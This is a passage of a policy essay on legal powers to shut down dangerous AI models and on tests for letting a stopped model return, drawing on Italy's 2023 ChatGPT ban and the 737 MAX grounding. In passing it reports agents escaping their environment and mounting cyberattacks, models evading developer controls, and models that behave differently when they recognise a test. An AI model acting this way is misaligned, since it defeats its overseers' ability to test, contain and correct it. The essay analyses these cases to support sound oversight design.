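California published its own plan on November 18, 2026. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including ways to ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate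 shutdown in an emergency.

The state would use this shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The company would therefore have the first chance to act. This limit is useful because the company knows its own systems and may have a narrower option than a full shutdown.

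Legislators would still have to define what counts as a refusal. The 90-minute deadline that officials reportedly gave Anthropic in June might be fair when an agent is attacking a hospital, but not when the dispute is over a filter. The state's power should also cover companies that agree to a shutdown but fail to complete it, as OpenAI did when it missed a checkpoint in July.

Observers disagree on how clearly the plan defines an emergency. Bureau of AI objects that the word requires judgment and does not specify what evidence officials need, but it relied on summaries of the recommendations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "sharp and tightly focused" and noted its detailed guidance on shutdown authority, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bullock has worked on emergency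 powers over AI, so his praise deserves some weight. But the report's guidance is not binding, and the trigger, time limit and role of the courts will depend on the wording of a statute.

Court review matters more for a California shutdown law than for a federal one. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so a state order could stop a model for users in Texas and France as well. A company could argue that the state was regulating commerce far beyond its borders, and the state could reply that it was ordering a local company to stop a dangerous activity on the company's own premises. If the statute sent every order to a judge within a few days, both sides would at least get an early ruling.

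California can already go to court without the new power. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the recommendations over cyberattacks by the company's agents. The lawsuit came four months after the Hugging Face attack, so it can be used to assign responsibility but not to stop an attack in progress.

The plan would also give officials earlier warning. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days under SB 53, and would have to show that they can shut down their models. Independent auditors would test models during training as well as after release. The experts suggest the state might assign the auditors, so that labs no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

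Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike most existing powers, the cap would apply to work inside a lab long before anything is for sale. It would be much harder to enforce than a shutdown order, because officials would have to determine how much of a lab's research its models were doing. The plan therefore calls for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

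A proposed California ballot initiative would let a new commission issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm", according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, so the commission could act before an incident occurred. It could also revoke a company's annual certification and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's abilities.

### Other proposals in Washington

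Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A danger can be immediate before anybody has been hurt, so this trigger could cover the pathogen design that Lieu's bill misses. The trigger is also vaguer than the one in Lieu's bill, and much will depend on what the sponsors mean by the "due process" they promise. They were still asking for comments on the text.

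Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

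A power to block releases would have been little use in either of the summer's cases, because OpenAI's research model was internal and Fable was already public. To deal with emergencies, the Senate's bill will also have to cover models already in use and models that a company keeps for itself.

Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to notify the department no more than 72 hours after finishing the evaluation. At the department's request, a federal judge could then halt the release of the model or stop people from using it.

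Under Anthropic's proposal, the risk would have to be "foreseeable" and "imminent", and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Critics object that AI companies would be deciding how many casualties are acceptable. That is a little unfair, because any law with a casualty threshold has to choose a number, and Lieu's bill uses ten deaths. Anthropic's figures also refer to harm that officials expect, so a judge could act before anyone died.

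The more serious problem is delay. An imminent risk could cause harm before a scheduled assessment finishes, and the evaluator then has up to 72 hours to report it. The court step need not be slow, since a judge can issue a temporary restraining order quickly. Anthropic could improve its draft by requiring evaluators to report an imminent risk within hours and by letting the department go to court on evidence from anyone.

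Anthropic also proposes barring other federal departments from suspending models under the new framework. After June, the company understandably wants a judge and a single department in charge. A judge offers real protection against political orders. But the Commerce Department could still act under other laws unless the final text removed those powers, and Congress should be wary of removing a fast power before it knows the replacement works.

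| Proposal | What officials must find | Who can stop the model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | Published in November; needs legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outline published in November |
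| Senate negotiators' draft | The model is unsafe to release | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | No text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk above a set level of harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | With lawmakers by October |

The proposals also differ on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate draft would override them, while Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress adopts the Senate's approach, it could cancel California's shutdown power soon after the state creates it. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. States get the evidence for a shutdown through these rules, so losing them could weaken a state's emergency power even if that power survived.

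### The objections

Klaassen and Frazier complain that nobody knows who can trigger a shutdown or when one is justified. This applies less to Lieu's bill than to the others, because Lieu and Moran have named an official and defined four kinds of incident. Their definitions are uneven, however. The $100 million damage threshold is impossible to verify during the first hour of an attack, while almost any odd behaviour by an agent might count as pursuing an unintended goal.

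Observable events would make better triggers. Bureau of AI advises companies to write down concrete signals for escalating an incident, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and this would work for a statute too. An official could confirm within minutes that an agent had reached a network it should not have been able to reach. In OpenAI's case, officials could have used this trigger weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

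Critics also fear that officials will use an emergency power to punish companies they dislike. The suspicion that politics played a part in the June order makes this fear reasonable. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his process is better than an export letter because it requires a finding, a proportionate response, consultation, a report to Congress and access to a court. But the Secretary who issues an order also decides petitions to reconsider it, and can refuse one by doing nothing for five days. Sending the petition to a judge, or to a small technical panel outside the department, would protect companies better and need not slow the original order.

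The bill's power over individual users has attracted less attention than the switch. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and the Secretary could order these suspensions after a covered incident. The response must be proportionate to the incident, so an official could not lawfully use a malfunctioning payment agent as an excuse to suspend a journalist's account. But terms of service are often broad, and the journalist would have no right under the bill to petition to get the account back.

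This makes Londono's objection about protected speech stronger than it would be for the shutdown power alone. People use chatbots to write, read and look things up, so shutting one down affects much lawful expression. In the bill's favour, its triggers mostly concern what a system does rather than the opinions it expresses. A court might accept an order to stop an agent that is attacking computers but reject one that cuts off a user for breaking a company's rules. Lieu does not discuss speech in the announcement. Removing terms of service from the clause would do little harm, because companies can enforce their own terms.

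Hospitals and other customers that depend on a model are poorly protected too. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the act doesn't repeat this duty for issuing an order. Customers receive notice, but only the AI company can petition, so a hospital with evidence that a shutdown is endangering patients would have to persuade the company to raise it. The act could let such customers ask for an exemption, or require orders to allow time to switch to a backup unless the danger is immediate.

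Supporters answer the worry about business by comparing shutdown controls to brakes. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, who expects developers that can control their agents to win more customers. He is probably right about controls that the developer operates, but customers may feel differently if a government operates them, especially a foreign one, as the European reaction to the June order showed.

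The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that people want AI systems to have an off switch, but much weaker evidence that they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to use it for an unlimited time. Congress could require the shutdown capability without giving the Secretary that power. A company could still shut down only the copies of its AI system that it controls.

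Since Lieu introduced the bill, House Democrats have chosen him as their next caucus chair, and in late November he wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before its newly elected members take office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on December 8 he was still promoting the kill switch while preparing a wider AI safety bill. He wants federal AI rules to work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which generally lets states keep stricter rules.

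Any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. California's legislators could propose bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

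## Deciding that a stopped model can return

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no test for lifting an order. Officials could write most of one beforehand, because the steps are much the same whatever went wrong. Otherwise, they would have to devise the whole test while the model was off.

### The steps in order

The procedure begins with a written statement of what the developer must show before the model returns. Larkfield, the invented company whose agents changed bank details on invoices, might require that the repaired model make uninstructed changes to bank details on fewer than one in 100,000 invoices. Engineers can test that requirement, but not one that the model be "safe". The statement should also limit the damage the repair may do, for example by capping how many legitimate changes the model wrongly refuses.

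The same document should name the testers and the person who will sign the decision. In a lab, that person is the holder of restart authority. Choosing them before any results exist makes it harder to pick people who are already convinced that the model can return. The engineers who wrote the repair can help with the tests but should not run them alone, because they will tend to test for the failures they already had in mind.

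Testers then try to reproduce the original failure on the stopped version. If that version changes bank details in one of every 50 trials and the repaired version never does so in 1,000, the repair has probably worked. If the stopped version also passes all 1,000 trials, the test has not recreated the conditions of the incident, and the repaired version's clean result is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed.

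They then test variants, such as the same request in another language, with a different tool, or in the middle of a long task, because fixing the known problem may not be enough. When OpenAI restarted in July 2026, engineers had blocked the vulnerability they knew about, but agents reached the internet again within about a day.

The model should return in stages, as OpenAI's training later did, one workload at a time. The first users should be able to notice a failure, report it and recover from it. For Larkfield, that means customers who check every payment by hand. Each stage needs a set monitoring period before the next begins.

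Before the first stage, the person who signs should also decide what would trigger the stop again. People want a relaunch to succeed, so an ambiguous failure is easy to explain away. At Larkfield, a single confirmed change of bank details could suspend the payment tools again without a meeting. Anthropic has made a similar commitment for jailbreaks. If it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it will immediately begin deploying "preliminary mitigations". Anthropic does not specify whether these include withdrawing the model, which is what a customer or an official would most want to know.

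The last step is to record the reasons for the decision, including failed tests and any objections from the testers. If the fault comes back, the next commander will need to know what her colleagues already ruled out.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The probability that it passes all n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

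The table applies this to a model that handles a million conversations a day.

| Clean trials | The failure rate is probably below | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Three hundred trials without a fault show only that the fault rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, a team would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. A team that ran 10,000 trials would miss it about nine times out of ten.

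A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%. If engineers then change the model, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model. They also have to report every run. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a team that tries ten such runs has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result.

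These numbers can also set the length of each stage. If 1% of a million daily conversations go to the returning model, it takes 30 days to reach 300,000 conversations. At 10%, it takes three days. If monitoring catches only half of the failures, both periods double.

Larkfield's head of safety watched ten customers for one day before lifting the rest of his order. If they processed 3,000 invoices that day without a failure, that supported a failure rate below one in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would have taken 100 days without a failure at that volume. His decision can still be defended, because the engineers had traced the fault to a particular update. People can reasonably rely on fewer trials when they know why a model failed and can show that the cause is gone, but if they don't know the cause, the trials are nearly all the evidence they have.

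### When the trials are not independent

An attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it, rather than sending requests at random. A jailbreak might turn up in only one ordinary conversation in a billion and still succeed every time for someone who knows it. Testing 300 rewordings of a known jailbreak is closer to running one trial than 300, since a filter that detects the first will probably detect most of the rest.

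Fable 5's new classifier blocked about 99% of attempts using Amazon's technique, but attackers can also retry. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This matters less if the answers that get through are harmless, and Anthropic expects them to lack the detail an attacker needs.

Requiring that nobody can bypass the safeguards before a model returns, as some officials reportedly wanted for Fable 5, could keep the model offline permanently. A better condition is that skilled testers, given a stated amount of time and access, fail to unlock a specified dangerous ability. This test measures how much effort an attack takes, so its result should not be converted into a failure rate.

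The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its failure rate in use can then differ from its failure rate in tests, and 300,000 clean tests put an upper bound only on the latter. More tests of the same kind do not help. Testers can make the trials harder to recognise by replaying real tasks, and can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. But the best evidence comes from real use, so such a model should return first without the tools it could do most harm with. It might still behave well only until it gets those tools back, which is a reason to start a new watching period each time one is restored.

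### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately and would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days earlier, a leak had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government and withdrew the service, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023).

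The authority's panel spoke to OpenAI's managers by video on April 5 and ratified the order three days later. On April 11 it published its conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to write a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and show it to users when they signed up. It had to let people object to this use and correct false statements about themselves. It also had to change its legal basis for training on users' data and ask users their age.

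Two measures could wait. OpenAI had until May 15 to run an information campaign and until May 31 to submit a plan for real age checks, which it had to begin introducing by September 30. Splitting the deadlines was sensible because a form that asks for a user's age takes days to build, while reliable verification takes months. The authority also accounted for the technology's limits by letting OpenAI delete a person's data if it could not correct a false statement about them.

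ChatGPT returned two days before the deadline, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*. The April decision suspended the order from the day OpenAI completed the seven measures, so the panel did not have to vote again. OpenAI sent the authority a note describing what it had done. Anyone could check that the notices and forms existed, but the decision did not require an outside test of whether an objection kept somebody's data out of training. None of the nine measures dealt with the leak, so they gave users no assurance that OpenAI had fixed it, though it may already have done so.

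The authority kept its inquiry open and reserved the right to act urgently again. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered another awareness campaign. A court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law. Italians might have waited years for ChatGPT if its return had depended on settling that question.

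### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. A day earlier, the agency had said it saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). New evidence from the wreckage and satellites then pointed to a shared cause. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

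The order grounding the fleet, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), had no end date and listed no repairs. It would last until the FAA's head decided that the emergency no longer required it. It allowed test flights without passengers, so Boeing could gather evidence in the meantime. An order against an AI model should also allow controlled testing, or nobody will be able to show that the repair works.

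The FAA added conditions for the 737 MAX's return as its review went on. In April 2019 it expected Boeing's final software within weeks, and a draft report on training found that pilots would not need time in a simulator. In June the agency announced a newly discovered risk. FAA (2020) eventually listed seven safety issues, including an extremely unlikely computer failure that the review had uncovered. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and leave the pilot enough control to counter it. Boeing had also rerouted wiring that broke a separation rule, and the FAA had made simulator training compulsory.

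The FAA made every finding of compliance itself, although it normally delegates some of them to a unit inside Boeing. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, but most of the test data came from Boeing. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own.

A separate board of experts from NASA, the Air Force, the Transportation Department and the FAA, none of them involved in the original approval, checked the redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the training, and the public could comment on the proposed repairs. The board required 11 actions before the aircraft could return, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). It listed eight more that could wait, mostly because they also applied to older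 737s with long safety records. Four of those were still open when the board reported.

Testers should check whether a repair creates new faults as well as whether it fixes the old one. In one case, a bad sensor could make the pilot's control column shake, falsely warning of a stall. Foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence the warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and the FAA tried this in 42 simulator tests. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their harness properly fastened, and pulling the wrong one could create other hazards. The FAA rejected the repair because it decided that the false warning was the smaller risk.

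The FAA rescinded the order on November 18, 2020, and replaced it for the existing US fleet with a directive requiring repairs "before further flight", according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Airlines had to install the software, move the wiring, test the sensors, make a flight without passengers and retrain their pilots. The FAA inspected each newly built aircraft itself.

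Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, flew the 737 Max for two hours and expressed "100 percent confidence" in it, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service* (2020). No amount of testing can justify 100 percent confidence, and two hours adds very little to 4,000 hours. Less than five months after the FAA approved the aircraft's return, Boeing advised airlines to take some of them out of service again because of an unrelated electrical fault. The fault does not discredit the review, which had concentrated on the flight controls, but it shows that a decision to return something to service covers only the dangers somebody examined.

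| | ChatGPT in Italy | 737 MAX in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Time stopped | 29 days | 20 months |
| Conditions published | Nine measures, after 12 days | Proposed repairs after 17 months, final ones after 20 |
| Who verified them | The authority, relying largely on OpenAI's account | The FAA, with a separate board and foreign regulators, using mostly Boeing's test data |
| What stayed in force | The inquiry, the two later measures, and the power to act again | Compulsory repairs and training, and FAA inspection of new aircraft |

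The FAA took longer than Italy because it had to establish how an aircraft would behave in failures that might never happen, while most of Italy's conditions could be checked on a website. Most serious AI incidents will be more like the 737 MAX case.

### Conditions fixed early or negotiated later

A developer that knows the conditions from the start can work towards them, and officials can't demand more once it has met them. OpenAI met Italy's conditions 17 days after seeing them. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026, and the government lifted its order partly in return for promises about future models.

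The 737 MAX is the best argument against setting every condition for return early. If the FAA had committed in April 2019 to clearing the aircraft once the repairs it then expected were made, it might have had to let it fly without simulator training or protection against the computer failure. Investigators learn most of what they need to know after the stop begins, so a list of conditions written on the first day is mostly a first guess.

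But leaving the list of conditions open encourages reviewers to keep looking for new problems indefinitely. The FAA's conditions grew to cover safety concerns beyond those the crash investigations had identified. That is acceptable for an aircraft because it has to meet a fixed set of published rules, but there is no equivalent set for an AI model.

The best compromise is for an order to state within days which danger it addresses and how low the risk must be, but to let the required tests and repairs change. Officials could add a condition later only if it concerns that danger, or if they have found another danger serious enough to justify a stop by itself. They should publish the reason for each addition, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Lesser faults can go on a second list with later deadlines, as they did in Italy and the MAX review.

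### Who should judge

The developer knows the model best and can test it fastest, but it loses money every day the model is off. It also controls much of the evidence. In October 2019 Boeing gave the Transportation Department messages between two employees about the MAX's original approval. Boeing had found the messages some months earlier, and the FAA complained that it should have received them immediately.

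The body that ordered the stop has less to gain from a hasty return, but it also has a reputation to protect. Lifting the order quickly may look like an admission that it was unnecessary, and officials will take the blame if the model fails again. If the same body originally approved the product, however, it can be biased towards lifting the order too soon. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and victims' families criticised its review and its alleged closeness to Boeing.

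A third party has less to gain or lose from the decision. It also knows less about the model, depends on the developer for access, and may want to be invited back, as METR acknowledged after reviewing OpenAI's incident. An evaluator paid by a government has a similar reason to please officials. A lab or agency that starts looking for an independent evaluator after the stop may also wait weeks for one with the right skills and clearance.

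Some of this bias can be measured. The FAA took away Boeing's right to issue safety certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. After eight months of comparable findings, it returned the job to Boeing in July 2026, according to FAA (2026). Checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is much easier than judging a new repair, so the result doesn't show that Boeing could be trusted with the redesign. But AI labs and outside testers could run a similar comparison on minor incidents by separately judging the same repaired model. If the lab's verdicts were regularly more favourable, regulators would know how much weight to give them in a major incident.

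After a serious stop, the developer should make the repair and hand over all its test results. An outside team that the lab or agency engaged in advance should repeat the most important tests and add some that the developer has not seen. If a government official ordered the stop, a different official should sign the decision to end it. The outside team should not have a veto, because it would then share the blame for a bad restart and would learn to refuse restarts. It should instead publish its advice, and anyone who restarts the model against that advice should have to explain why.

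## Setting the end in advance: expiry, renewal and review

A good test for when a suspended model can return to service helps only if someone has to apply it. Otherwise, the official who ordered the stop can put off the decision for months, and the company can only ask for one. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with emergency powers in wars, riots and market panics, and they usually respond by setting a time limit on the powers before an emergency begins.

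### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Roman Senate could propose that the two consuls, who normally ran the government, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself. The dictator had vast military and police powers for up to six months, and nobody could renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years and finds none who broke the time limit. A dictator could also leave early. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after about two weeks.

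*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats Rome as the classic model of emergency government. It stresses that one body decided whether there was an emergency and someone else used the powers. The dictator's task was to restore the existing order, so he could suspend laws but was not supposed to replace them. Separating the roles gave the consuls a reason not to appoint a dictator, since he would outrank them. An official who gains power by declaring an emergency has an incentive to declare one.

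The Roman record needs some caution because it is "widely cited but ill understood", according to *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*. The time limit also worked only as long as powerful men were willing to obey it, and it eventually failed. The Niskanen Center writes that Sulla "dented the republic and Caesar broke it". Sulla took the dictatorship without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar eventually held it for life.

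Rome's ban on renewing a dictator's term would suit AI badly. When a term ended, Rome could appoint another dictator if the war was still going on. But if an order against a dangerous model expired on a fixed day and nobody could renew it, the model could go back into use. The better lesson from Rome is that the person who uses an emergency power should not decide how long the emergency lasts.

### Rising majorities and their critics

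Ackerman thinks the Roman system is impractical today because a country is unlikely to replace its leader with a temporary dictator during a crisis. His alternative makes an emergency harder to continue the longer it lasts. He designed it for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when the government could temporarily detain suspects on weak evidence. The president could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, the emergency would lapse unless enough legislators voted to extend it.

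| Period | Support needed | Senators, out of 100, who could end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator". Its main effect is to give smaller and smaller minorities a veto, so a governing party cannot prolong an emergency to help itself in an election. It also helps cautious politicians change sides. A senator can vote for the emergency in the first week, when people are frightened, and against it four months later without looking weak on terrorism. Ackerman expects presidents to use their powers more mildly from the start, because they will need the opposition's votes later. He is flexible about the numbers, writing in The American Prospect that he has "no stake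 in these particular details".

A simple majority can keep renewing an emergency indefinitely. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Its parliament can declare one for at most a year at a time but can renew it without limit. Giving another body the power to renew is therefore not enough if that body never has to meet a higher standard.

Ackerman recognises that, under his scheme, an executive that needs 80% support has a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, so he also wants the political minority to control access to information. He also concedes that creating a special emergency regime may tempt officials to use it for middling crises.

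Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to the whole approach. They distrust talk of leaving the ordinary Constitution behind in times of peril. They see Ackerman's scheme as the most ambitious of many attempts to do something impossible, which is to free the government to act in a crisis without letting the crisis distort ordinary law. The scheme also rests on the assumption that attacks like September 11 will recur often. If they are rare, the country gains little from the scheme and still runs the risk that officials will misuse it.

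That assumption is easier to defend for AI. OpenAI alone had to stop work on its most capable models in both July and September 2026. Officials have also already improvised with export law, so the alternative to a designed emergency power is an improvised one.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and doubt that law can bind an executive in a crisis at all. Legislators and judges know less than the executive and act more slowly, so they defer to it, and a president who finds one statute inconvenient can usually find another. In their view, public opinion and the next election are what restrain presidents. Vermeule has also called Ackerman's plan self-defeating, because the political pressures that make the escalator necessary would also stop a legislature from adopting it or sticking to it.

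### Yearly renewal in the United States

The National Emergencies Act is the best evidence for Posner and Vermeule's view. Congress passed it in 1976, after a Senate committee had found four outdated emergencies still in force. The oldest, according to Little, was a banking emergency from 1933, and another was one President Truman had declared during the Korean War. The act ended the powers that depended on these emergencies, but only after two years, so the government had time to replace any it still needed.

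The act also limits new emergencies, according to the text the U.S. House of Representatives published in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, and Congress can end it at any time.

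In practice, renewal is a formality. The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies on November 5, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, which concerns Iran, dates from 1979. The U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* lists 22 consecutive renewals of the emergency declared after September 11, 2001. The 2023 notice gives only one reason, that the terrorist threat continues. In January 2026, President Trump renewed an emergency over energy supply without additional explanation (Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026).

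Presidents also renew emergencies in batches. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists three renewals on November 5, 2025, covering Iran, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese military companies. The list also shows that missing a renewal deadline can have little practical effect. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013 because nobody renewed it, but President Obama had declared a new one a year earlier that protected the same property. Another emergency, concerning Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late, and the government carried on as before.

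Congress rarely holds the six-monthly reviews. It has come to read the act as allowing but not requiring a vote every six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). A Senate committee reviewed one emergency twice around 1980, but the service found no public record of another such review until 2005. A review requirement does not limit an emergency if the emergency continues when the review is skipped.

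The National Emergencies Act originally let both houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president did not have to sign. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that such resolutions are unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so it usually needs two-thirds of both houses. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution, which President Biden signed, ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it.

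### Who has to act when time runs out

The most important choice in designing an emergency power is whether an order lapses or continues if nobody acts. If it lapses, the holder of the power has to gather evidence and persuade people to renew it. Otherwise, the company, its customers and the public have to make the case for ending it, usually without seeing the evidence.

In February 2019, for example, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. The first time, 59 of 100 senators voted to end it. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

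The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that members of Congress have introduced several times, would reverse the default. An emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it, as Aftergood (2019) explains in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. Under that rule, the same 59 senators could have ended the border emergency in March 2019 by voting no, after one month instead of 23.

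Similar proposals differ mainly in the number of days. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would allow 20 days on which each house is in session. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose 10 to 14 calendar days, according to EconoTimes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a newer version of the bill, would also restrict what a president can do after Congress has failed to approve an emergency, including declaring it again. Without such a rule, a president could start a new period every month by declaring the same emergency again.

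Emergencies lapse by default under the National Emergencies Act, but presidents keep them in force by renewing their own powers with a one-sentence notice. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the effort of renewing matters. Suppose a stop is no longer necessary. If officials must justify each renewal, and do so only half the time, the chance that the stop survives three renewals is 0.5³, or about 13%. If renewal takes only a form letter, and they send it 98% of the time, the chance is 94%. With no deadline, and a 20% chance each month that the company persuades officials to lift the stop, it has a 51% chance of lasting three months. In this example, a deadline that is too easy to extend is worse than no deadline.

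An expiry date can also fail to end controls if officials have another power to fall back on. Congress used to let its main export control law lapse from time to time, and presidents declared emergencies to keep the export rules in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The last emergency was still in force in June 2026, although Congress had passed a permanent law in 2018.

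### Shorter limits in Britain, Canada and the stock market

Other laws set much tighter limits. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they last at most 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new regulations, but must put them before Parliament each time. Parliament can also amend regulations or end them early.

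No government has used this power, so nobody knows how well its limits work. The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that they may be strict enough to make ministers avoid the power. Ministers based most lockdown rules in England on public health law, which gives Parliament 28 days to approve urgent regulations, and Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act. Ministers had other reasons too, but the case supports Posner and Vermeule's point that governments use the loosest power available. If an AI statute were strict, governments could likewise use export letters instead.

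Canada passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had used too freely, and has since invoked it. The cabinet can declare a public order emergency for 30 days, but within seven sitting days it must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration. If either house refuses, the declaration ends. Each extension also needs confirmation from both houses. Other kinds of emergency have their own limits, from 60 days for an international emergency to 120 days for a war.

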